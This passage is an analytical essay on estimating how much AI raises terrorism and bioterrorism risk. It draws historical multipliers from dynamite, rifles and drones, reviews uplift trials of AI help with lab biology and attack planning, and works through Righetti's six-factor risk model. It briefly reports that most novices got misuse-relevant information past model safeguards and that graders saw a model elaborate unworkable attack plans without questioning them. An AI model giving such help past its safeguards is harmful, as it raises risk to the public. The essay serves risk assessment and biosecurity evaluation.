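The Kalashnikov rifle illustrates both parts of the argument. The Soviet Union kept it from other countries until 1956, and it spread around the world only after Soviet allies began making it. Rebels won 35% of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950. Cronin warns that the rifle was only one reason for the increase, and the end of the European empires was surely another.

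Studies of terrorist innovation focus more on the attackers. *Terrorist Innovation* (Dolnik, 2016) argues that terrorists mostly copy and adapt, that the technologies they use are never completely new, and that effective innovation has come in small steps. Dolnik's *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007) compares organisations including Aum Shinrikyo to explain why some innovate more than others. Few single characteristics separated the innovative groups from the conservative ones, though certain combinations helped. At the 2010 workshop, Dolnik also stressed the role of chance in recruitment, such as when someone with a rare skill happens to join. Gary Ackerman agreed, adding that although terrorists are unlikely to become scientists, a scientist could become a terrorist.

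The two accounts are compatible. Cronin explains which tools are likely to spread, and Dolnik explains why most groups ignore even a promising tool until a leader, a setback or a new recruit gives them a reason to try it. Both suggest that AI will first help with attacks that terrorists already know how to carry out. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) reports at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, which is consistent with this prediction. A chatbot meets most of Cronin's criteria, but a contagious pathogen fails several of them because an attacker cannot easily make, test or aim one.

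Cronin's list explains past adoption better than it predicts future adoption. Deborah Avant, a reviewer in the roundtable, points out that almost all the criteria also describe technologies that are useful for good purposes. Most cheap, simple and portable products never become weapons, so meeting the criteria isn't enough to predict that a technology will become one.

### Multipliers a forecaster might borrow

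These cases support different multipliers for different quantities. The ranges below are judgements from a small number of cases, not statistical intervals.

| Quantity | Plausible multiplier | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using one particular tactic, after ten to twenty years | 3–20 | Suicide bombing (8), dynamite (perhaps 20) |
| The same, from almost no earlier attacks | Up to 50–100 | Mexican drone attacks |
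| All attacks, whatever the method | 1–3 | Mexican homicides, jihadist attacks in the West |
| Chance that an armed campaign succeeds | 1–1.6 | Kalashnikov |
| Deaths per attack | 1–30 | Early dynamite (1), suicide bombing (30) |

The dynamite figure is the weakest. If Cronin's 1,291 bombings cover the same years as the American ones, 1867 to 1934, they average 19 a year. The multiplier of about 20 assumes one bombing a year before dynamite, which is a guess. Tschantret (2019), in *The old terrorism*, notes that most terrorism datasets begin in the 1970s and offers one that starts in 1860, but the new dataset records the formation of terrorist groups, not their attacks.

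The first and third rows differ so much because a tactic can grow quickly while displacing others. If a tactic starts with share s of all attacks, grows m-fold, and replaces other attacks in a fraction d of the new cases, then

multiplier for all attacks = 1 + s × (m − 1) × (1 − d)

If a tactic that makes up 1% of attacks grows twentyfold, but 80% of the added attacks would otherwise have been carried out by other means, total attacks rise by only about 4%. Similarly, in Pape's data, the yearly number of international terrorist incidents of all kinds fell from 666 in 1987 to 348 in 2001, while suicide attacks became much more common.

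A forecaster estimating the chance of a biological attack should use a multiplier for a single tactic, while a government planning its whole counterterrorism budget should use a multiplier for all attacks. In Righetti's model, strong AI assistance raises the yearly risk of a lone-actor epidemic nearly sevenfold. That increase is well within the historical range for a single tactic but would be far too high as a forecast for terrorism in general.

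The historical ratios already reflect any changes in how many people attempted attacks and how many of them the police stopped, so a forecaster who uses one of these ratios should not adjust the rate for those changes again.

An analyst in 1871, four years after dynamite was patented, would have seen little sign of the bombing campaigns to come. Chatbots have been widely available for about four years, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is equally compatible with a large eventual multiplier and with a multiplier of one, meaning no change in risk.

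### How far the comparison holds

Famous cases exaggerate the average effect of a new technology, because people write books about the technologies that mattered. Cronin says that *Power to the People* is not a random sample, though it does discuss ballistite, guncotton and gelignite, explosives that failed to catch on as dynamite did. Rasmussen and Hafez's workshop recommended more research on failed innovations, and Lawfare has suggested more research on Islamic State's abandoned experiments.

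A forecaster can allow for this by averaging over success and failure. If a new technology has probability p of catching on and then multiplies attacks by m, the expected multiplier is

p × m + (1 − p) × 1

If one technology in four succeeds, as with Cronin's explosives, and each success has a multiplier of 20, the average multiplier is 5.75. Even this success rate may be too low. Terrorists had less need for guncotton once they had dynamite, and the Irish Republican Army used gelignite heavily in the 1970s. Counting high explosives as a single class would give one success out of one.

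Other causes are harder to separate from the effect of the technology. Mass-market newspapers, emigration and labour conflict all grew alongside dynamite, and Islamic State's drone programme depended on territory, specialist staff and suppliers in several regions. Comparing places that had the same technology at the same time helps a little. Britain, Italy, Spain and Russia all had dynamite after 1900, yet Britain had almost no anarchist attacks while Russia had thousands of victims. This variation is larger than any effect of access in the table, which suggests that misjudging politics could distort a forecast more than misjudging AI.

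Dynamite also gave its buyers destructive power directly, whereas a chatbot gives its users advice, and they still have to find materials and do the work. Past attempts to teach terrorists had mixed results. The graduates of the Brooklyn school did little damage, and the wider Fenian campaign ended with eighteen men in prison and three bombers dead, according to History Ireland's *Dynamite Campaign*. The Times Square bomber had trained with the Pakistani Taliban, but his bomb failed to explode. In late 2024 Islamic State still sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach its West African affiliate to use drones, although anybody can buy a drone and watch videos about flying it.

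These examples favour a low multiplier for advice alone, but none of them involved anything quite like AI advice. Unlike AI, a manual cannot answer questions or work out why something failed, and a human trainer might be an informer. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI combines the flexibility of human guidance with the secrecy of working alone.

AI developers can defend against misuse in a way that Nobel could not. Jennifer Spindel observes in the roundtable that Nobel did not collect information on the groups that used dynamite, while drones made by the Chinese company DJI sent location data back to the manufacturer. An AI company can likewise monitor conversations on its own servers and refuse to help. It can do neither when somebody downloads a model and runs it privately, which makes such a model more like dynamite.

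The multipliers for deaths per attack are the least safe to apply to AI misuse. None of the weapons in these cases spreads from victim to victim, so the range of 1 to 30 cannot be used to estimate deaths from an epidemic.

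## Measuring how much AI helps an attacker

Manuals and training camps are a poor guide to how much an AI adviser would help, so researchers try to measure that help, or "uplift", directly. A RAND-led paper (abstract reprinted by Signature Science, 2026) defines human uplift studies as those that measure how AI affects people's performance "relative to a status quo", typically in a randomised trial. In biology, the status quo is usually internet access.

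Such a trial can help estimate only one of the four factors in the rate of attacks, the share of people able to succeed, and only the part of that share that depends on skill. The participants don't want to hurt anyone, and they don't have to hide their work, persuade a supplier to sell to them, or continue for months without pay and at risk of prison.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of the first of these studies, run by RAND. It asked 36 people, from novices to experts, to play attackers and write plans for a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. One chatbot slightly lowered the plans' average score and another slightly raised it, but neither difference was significant. The novices' plans had flaws that made success extremely unlikely. But the participants used the public versions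 of the chatbots, which often refused to help, so the study partly measured refusals. OpenAI avoided this problem the same year by using a less restricted model in a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and the model. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, biologists with the model scored 0.88 higher than those without it, and students 0.25 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies graded written plans and tested models that are now several generations old.

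### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of novices doing hands-on laboratory work. Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran this one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Luca Righetti, who built the model of lone-actor risk, was one of the paper's senior authors.

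The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, with a firewall blocking every known AI tool. Both groups attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists grading the samples did not know which group each came from.

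Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks, which together imitate the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three. The rates for individual tasks come from the trial paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
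| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the bottom row, four people succeeded in the AI group and five in the other. Two more successes in the AI group would have turned a 21% disadvantage into an 18% advantage. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

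The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

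The upper limits are probably the most useful numbers for a risk estimate. In Righetti's scenario with strong AI assistance, science and engineering graduates are eleven times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. The trial's results suggest that an effect that large is very unlikely for mid-2025 models, at least among novices with eight weeks to work. They don't refute the scenario, because it assumes stronger assistance than those models gave.

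There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells, though the difference just missed the usual standard of significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at this, against 63% of the other group, which met the standard (P = 0.025). With this many comparisons, one such result could easily be luck. The AI group also led at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are far from independent, since somebody who never starts a task fails every step of it. Still, being further along at the end of week eight could matter for an attacker, who could keep going after the point when the participants had to stop.

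People who used the models more heavily did not do better at growing cells. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became somewhat less confident that the models were helping, while the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

### Wrong advice

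Many people read the result as evidence that a chatbot cannot teach manual skill. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task.

Before doing any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them. This can be done entirely on a computer, so a chatbot should be good at it. Notebooks from the 60 AI users who requested materials showed that 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) completed the task. The original count had made poor lab technique seem the obvious reason for most failures, because it found that 56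 of the 60 had requested the correct pieces. But many of those 56 had requested incorrect pieces as well.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

A rough calculation shows how much the wrong choices might have lowered the AI group's success rate. If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task. That is 32% of the AI group, or about 1.75 times the internet-only group's 18%. The estimate is generous, because people who chose correctly were probably also more careful at the bench. That ratio is also within the range that Hong and colleagues had already estimated for a typical task. Better advice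 on DNA alone could not have helped many more people complete all three core tasks, because only about 14 people in the AI group produced the virus.

The reanalysis therefore explains the AI group's low success rate better than it explains why the groups did not differ. The internet-only participants had no chatbot to mislead them, but they did only about as well as the AI group. To estimate how much the wrong advice reduced uplift, we would need to know how many internet-only participants also chose the wrong pieces.

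Trials like this one go out of date quickly. In a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Righetti writes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers use for each release. This would work for a model whose safeguards the developer can tighten after release, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

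### Tests on a computer

Novices gain much more from AI when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

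*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, reports that the accuracy behind this multiple was about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The ratio of those rates is 3.4, so the published figure must come from a different way of averaging. The post mainly argues that people who are right 17% of the time are still not competent. That is fair, but the multiple still matters in a risk estimate that multiplies factors together, if an attacker really has to complete the task.

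The success rate without AI also limits how many times higher the rate with AI can be. In the Active Site trial, 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, so even a perfect adviser could have raised success only 1.8-fold. If novices answer a set of questions correctly 5% of the time, their score could rise twentyfold. This may explain some of the gap between the two studies, and some may come from the difference between answering a question and keeping cells alive.

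The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were evidently not getting the best out of the models. A model that works through the computer-based steps by itself would remove that limitation. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse despite the models' safeguards, which is a reason to doubt that refusals stop most amateurs.

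### Trials with trained biologists

Most AI developers release each major model with a system card, a document that describes the model and its safety tests. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports two trials with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons.

In the first, participants had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult virus that scientists have already described in print. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten people who had used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also scored significantly higher than the six people who had only the internet, earning about 64% of the available points against 37%. But nobody produced a procedure that would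 have worked, and the best had two critical failures.

The average number of failures is hard to translate into a chance of success. If critical failures followed a Poisson distribution, the chance of having none would be e^(−6.6), or 0.14%, with the older model and e^(−4.3), or 1.4%, with the newer one. A one-third fall in the average would then make flawless procedures ten times as likely, and 12 participants would be far too few to detect the change. At 1.8 failures, the level below which Anthropic would consider the result notable, the chance would be 17%. For Mythos Preview, the real chance was probably lower than the Poisson figure, because the scores were more tightly bunched than that distribution predicts. All but two participants had at least four failures, possibly because nearly everyone failed at the same few steps.

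In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The graders judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. Several graders noted that the model had elaborated on unworkable ideas without questioning them. Anthropic describes no group without AI, so the trial tests whether biologists using the model reached a dangerous level but cannot measure how much the model helped them.

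Results for newer models follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, treats the model as able to help with known weapons but not new ones. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI had two specialists in pandemic science look for dangerous new ideas with GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they found it weak at combining known concepts into new threats.

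The models save trained people more and more time, but the plans remain flawed. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.2 and doubts that this kind of testing would give warning before a model overcomes the remaining weaknesses. That worry is reasonable because a steady improvement in average scores can hide a much faster rise in complete successes.

The time savings are also easy to overrate. The participants had 16 hours, or two working days, so the graders' estimate implies a saving of about 13 working days. If an attack would otherwise take a year, that saving would shorten it to a little over 11 months. Righetti's rule of thumb for persistence implies that the share of would-be attackers patient enough to finish would rise only from 8.3% to about 8.8%. A model that shortened the laboratory work would matter far more.

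### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How much AI can shorten laboratory work depends on what makes that work slow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Olvera emphasise tacit knowledge. Peppin and colleagues were also sceptical, but because they found much of the research speculative or weak in its methods. Their review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. Trials since then have addressed some of their criticisms of methods, and their conclusion about risk was never meant to cover the models of 2026.

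Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026) that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but they think the simplest route to misuse does not require it.

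The Active Site trial supports them on the basic skills. More than three-quarters of the internet-only group passed the test of handling small volumes of liquid, the sort of skill that Olvera says can take students more than fifty tries. Over half grew human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. But fewer than one in five completed either of the other core tasks, and the virus they were making was harmless and, in Active Site's view, simpler to build than influenza.

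Jia and colleagues also point to the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and to the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year. These figures are weaker evidence about lone actors, because the students had teachers, teammates and working equipment, and because the figures leave out everyone who tried to learn and gave up.

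Both sides may be right, but about different weapons. The state programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied wanted large quantities of reliable weapons, which takes a lot of judgement about production and delivery. Somebody trying to start an epidemic would need far less material. The argument depends on whether such a person could avoid the steps that need years of experience, and a trial with a harmless virus can't settle that.

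Automated laboratories could make manual skill less important. In a test that Turner describes, Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to do what would have been several weeks of work on three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. The model had to design the experiments, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. OpenAI says it has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

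The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility. A lone actor is unlikely to own one and would have to use somebody else's, whose operator could check customers and refuse suspicious work. With automation, an attacker would then need access to a facility instead of laboratory skill. That might help defenders, provided that operators make these checks and the equipment does not become affordable enough for individuals to own.

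### From a better score to more attacks

Righetti warns in a METR post that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in real life. The Active Site trial may understate it because participants had 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and only four hours of training in how to use AI. A determined attacker might spend a year getting better at both the biology and the prompting. But the trial also made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants received a laboratory, a stock of materials and hourly pay, and they could have their DNA checked within a day, which is clearer feedback than Aum Shinrikyo ever had on its biological work.

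Many of these conditions applied to both groups, so they affect the success rates more directly than the ratio between them. An analyst could therefore reasonably use the trial's ratio while rejecting its rates. The disabled safety filters are an exception because they helped only the AI group, so the analyst should adjust the ratio separately for safeguards.

Attacks would not increase by the same ratio as laboratory success, even if that ratio were measured perfectly. The people who succeed in the laboratory only with AI's help are, by definition, less capable than those who would have succeeded anyway, and they may be more likely to fail at other stages. Suppose that ten of 1,000 would-be attackers could do the laboratory work unaided, and that five of those ten would also find materials, avoid the police and carry out a release. If AI enables another 90 to do the laboratory work, but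 only nine of them complete the other stages, laboratory success rises tenfold while attacks rise from five to 14, or 2.8-fold. The increase in attacks would be larger if AI also helped with the other stages or encouraged more people to try.

Much of the risk also comes from people whom a trial of novices does not represent, such as experts and states. If novices account for a share f of the present risk, and AI multiplies their contribution by m while leaving the rest alone, then

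multiplier for the total risk = 1 + f × (m − 1)

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how they would judge the risk of a human-caused outbreak if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the risk. The formula also gives a doubling if novices account for a quarter of the risk and a fivefold uplift in the laboratory means novices cause five times as many outbreaks. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, for example by giving novices a larger share of the risk and expecting most of them to fail outside the laboratory.

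A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how much it adds to the models people can already use, but somebody adjusting a historical base rate needs a comparison with the tools that past attackers had. The participants without AI in 2025 had video demonstrations, online journals and modern laboratory supplies, none of which Aum Shinrikyo had in 1990. A trial can therefore find no uplift from AI even though an amateur's chances have improved considerably since most of the attacks in the record.

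## Combining the parts into one estimate

Two hypothetical worlds each average one successful mass-casualty attack per century. In the busy world, people make ten attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. In the quiet world, people make one attempt every fifty years, with a 50% chance of success. If AI raised the chance of success to 50% in both, the busy world would go from one successful attack a century to five a year. The quiet world would still average one a century, because attempts there already had a 50% chance of success.

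An analyst who knows only the base rate cannot tell which of these worlds is the real one, although their expected numbers of future successes differ 500-fold. Averaging the two forecasts, weighted by probability, does not help much. If the analyst gives the busy world just a 10% chance of being real, the average is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.51 successes a year, and nearly all of that comes from the busy world.

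Even an incomplete count of failed plots can be more useful for forecasting AI misuse than an exact count of deaths. Over fifty years, the busy world would have about 500 attempts and the quiet world about one. If only one attempt in a hundred became public, people in the busy world would still know of about five failures, while people in the quiet world would probably know of none.

### Righetti's six factors

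Righetti's model of lone-actor epidemics starts with the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. It multiplies this number by the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, the share of those who would also get past screening, the police and other practical obstacles, and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people and the average death toll if it does.

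The table shows the first four factors. Where a cell has two figures, the first is without AI assistance and the second is for the scenario with strong assistance.

| Factor | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Science or engineering degree | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% / 40% | 1% / 11% | 0.05% / 1% |
| Would get past the obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
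| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Completed attacks per year | 0.585% / 1.170% | 0.156% / 3.432% | 0.026% / 1.040% |

For people with doctorates and no AI, for example, the calculation is

150,000 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.3 / 1,000,000 = 0.00585

Adding the three groups gives a 0.77% chance of a completed attack each year, or about one attack every 130 years. Righetti puts the chance that a release causes an epidemic at 20%, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%. With strong AI assistance, the same steps give 5.6% for an attack and 1.1% for an epidemic. Righetti's own figure for the AI scenario is slightly lower, at 1.05%, because it comes from a simulation that draws each factor from a range.

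The model's summary table mislabels the obstacles row as the share "caught or otherwise stopped". Someone who rebuilt the model using that label would let through too few specialists and too many of everyone else. These errors happen to cancel in the scenario without AI, where the rate of attacks stays at 0.77%, so checking that figure alone would not reveal the mistake. In the AI scenario, however, the chance of an epidemic would come out at 2.4% instead of 1.1%.

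The model combines the busy and quiet worlds. People with doctorates make one attempt every 22 years, with a 13% chance of completing an attack, which resembles the quiet world. Everyone else makes 2.6 attempts a year, each with about a 0.07% chance of completing an attack, which is very close to the busy world. Without AI, people with doctorates account for under 2% of attempts but 76% of the risk. In the AI scenario, everyone else accounts for 79% of the risk.

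### Where the increase comes from

Righetti defines the AI scenario partly by the result of a possible trial, in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to complete the laboratory work. That result would directly change only one number in the table. The other changes are based on Righetti's judgements about what else would probably be true if AI were that capable. Making the changes one at a time shows how much each adds to the estimate.

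| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Success among people without such degrees rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.56% |
| Success among doctorate holders doubles to 40% | 0.68% |
| Intent doubles among everyone without a doctorate | 1.13% |

Nearly half of the rise (46%) comes from the last row, the assumed increase in intent. Without that assumption, the risk would go up about 4.4-fold instead of sevenfold. But this share depends on the order in which the changes are applied. If intent doubled and nothing else changed, the risk would rise by only 0.04 percentage points, because so few of the extra people who tried could succeed. The two changes are much more dangerous together, and any method of dividing their joint effect between them involves an arbitrary choice.

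The obstacles row does not change, even though the scenario includes an AI system that is good at planning attacks. Righetti assumes that the AI's advice helps people get past the obstacles just enough to offset the lower ability of people who needed AI to make the virus. This may be roughly right, but it is a guess. The starting value is also unclear, since Righetti's text gives 50% for people without doctorates and the table gives 26%. With 50%, the AI scenario would come to about 2%.

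To forecast the risk for the coming year, the analyst has to weight the 0.15% estimate, which leaves out AI assistance, and the 1.1% estimate, which assumes that this assistance is strong and that developers add no further safeguards. If there is a 30% chance that would-be attackers have assistance this good, the forecast is 0.3 × 1.13% + 0.7 × 0.15%, or about 0.45%. The Active Site trial is evidence against such a large effect from mid-2025 models, but nobody has run a comparable trial on the models of late 2026.

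### How wide the range is

Righetti's 90% credible intervals are 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. To calculate each one, a computer picks a random value from each factor's range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this 100,000 times. The interval contains the middle 90% of the results.

The ranges of the separate factors do not simply multiply, because it is unlikely that every factor is at its highest or lowest value at once. Call the top of a range divided by the bottom its spread. If the factors are independent and roughly lognormal (meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve), then

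(log of total spread)² = sum of (log of each factor's spread)²

For doctorate holders, the spreads are 10 for the number of people, 10 for laboratory success, 2.5 for the obstacles and 100 for intent. Multiplying them would give 25,000. The formula gives

√(1² + 1² + 0.4² + 2²) = 2.48, and 10^2.48 ≈ 300

Righetti's simulation has the same spread for this group, from 0.02% to 6% a year for a completed attack.

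Intent contributes more to the spread of the estimate than any other factor. Knowing intent exactly would reduce the spread from 300 to about 30, while knowing every other factor exactly would reduce it only to 100. Intent is also one of the hardest factors to estimate.

For all three groups combined, Righetti's range for a completed attack is 0.1% to 8%, so the top is only 80 times the bottom. This range is narrower than those for the separate groups, presumably because the simulation draws each group's values separately, so an overestimate for one group often offsets an underestimate for another. But the errors are probably shared, since somebody who has underestimated how many biologists want to start an epidemic has probably made the same mistake about engineers. The combined range should therefore be wider than the published one.

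Correlation between the steps one person has to complete also affects the estimate. As a rough check on the laboratory figure for specialists, Righetti considers a procedure with 14 difficult steps and a 3% chance of error at each, a rate taken from surgery. If the steps are independent, 0.97¹⁴, or 65%, of people complete the procedure. At the other extreme, if the same 3% of people make all the errors, 97% complete it. Righetti corrects for this by judgement instead of adding a formal correlation, to keep the model simple.

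Righetti also varies the inputs for graduates. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only their laboratory success rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rises, to one person per million. They exceed 100,000 if both rise, which an analyst who tests one input at a time would miss.

### Checking the result against the record

If the annual chance of a completed attack is 0.77%, the chance of fifty years without one is 68%. If the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, the chance of fifty years without one is 93%. The model therefore fits the record, but so would many others. Even if attacks were five times as frequent as the model implies, the chance of seeing none in fifty years would be 15%.

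The direct estimates are 1% a year from the Jeffreys prior and 0.02% to 1% from the power law in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, so they do not narrow the risk much. The model's estimate of 0.15% lies within that range, but this is only mildly reassuring because an estimate could easily fall within a range that wide.

The count of attempts is a tougher test, because the model implies about six times as many attempts as START's database contains. If the database were complete and intent were six times lower in every group, the risk would be about 0.03% without AI and 0.19% with it, which is still a sevenfold increase.

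That test provides very little evidence about people with doctorates, however, because the model predicts only one or two attempts by them in thirty years. They also account for most of the risk without AI. If they were no more likely to try than other graduates, the risk without AI would drop to 0.05%, but the risk with AI would drop only to 0.92%, so AI would multiply the risk by 19 instead of seven. That assumption would fit the view of the reviewers who thought technical training makes radicalisation less likely. As in the two imagined worlds, AI can add more risk when less of the past risk came from people who were already capable.

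### Models with fewer factors

Some analysts use only three factors. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose

expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per success

and calculate it with and without AI. Kempkey and colleagues use the same three factors for catastrophic terrorism, but judge only which way each will move. They think AI-assisted planning will probably raise the number of attempts and the success rate, and they consider greater severity a realistic possibility. This is easier to defend than a number, but it leaves a great deal open. If all three factors rise by 5%, expected harm goes up by 16%. If all three rise by 50%, it more than triples.

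Anterola and colleagues give numbers for the three factors for cyberattacks but decline to do so for biological attacks. Nobody has ever observed a sophisticated modern biological attack from start to finish, so experts can refine their estimates of its frequency, success rate or harm but have no outcomes to test them against. This is also a serious objection to Righetti's total. It applies less to some of the individual factors, which is a good reason to use six instead of three. Universities count their graduates, laboratory trials can measure success rates, and natural epidemics are a guide to death tolls.

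Another of their points concerns steps that an attacker can complete in more than one way. For such a step,

chance of success = 1 − (chance that every route fails)

If there are three independent routes to an attack and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An analyst who considers only one route will put the chance at 10%. Models that multiply one probability per step can therefore understate the risk, unless whatever blocks one route also blocks the others.

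Carpenter and colleagues start from the compound Poisson process, a model used by insurers that extends the Poisson model by giving each event a loss of random size. The average yearly loss is the rate of events times the average loss per event, as in Righetti's last step, but insurers also need to know how the losses are spread over time. On Righetti's figures, more than 99.8% of years without AI would have no deaths from this cause, and the rest would average 2.5 million.

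In the simplest version, the size of a loss is independent of how often losses occur, but AI could change both. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 because the average epidemic is four times as deadly.

### Strong actors and weak actors

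In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether a biological attack is more likely to come from many people with few resources or from a few powerful actors. In their model, an actor has to complete a series of steps. The chance of completing each step is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply at some level of power, and then levels off. The number of actors falls as power increases, following a power law, so weak actors are by far the most common. They find that the likely culprit is still a powerful actor, but that this quickly shifts to weaker actors as the number of steps falls.

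As a simplified example, suppose one strong actor has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, and 1,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance per step.

| Steps | Expected successes by the strong actor | Expected successes by all the weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 27 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

With ten steps, the strong actor is about 59 times as likely to be responsible as all the weak actors together. With three steps, the weak actors together are 37 times as likely to be responsible as the strong one. An AI system that removed several steps, or made them trivial, could therefore change both the total risk and which actors most of it comes from. In Righetti's model, the risk shifts similarly, from doctorate holders to everyone else.

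When the steps differ in difficulty, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest step limits the actors most. If the weak actors in the three-step example had only a 0.1% chance of completing one of the steps, their expected successes would fall from 27 to 0.09, and the strong actor would again be the main threat. Montague (2023) stresses this possibility in a reply to their paper, but he says they concluded that weak actors are most of the danger. In their model, that is true only when the chain is short.

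Righetti's total leaves out the strongest actors. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes the biosecurity specialists Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who think the field pays too much attention to a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little to states and terrorist groups. Righetti accepts that other threats need their own analysis and suggests treating the estimate as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. A developer should not compare this lower bound with a limit on total risk as if the other sources were zero.

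### From deaths to decisions

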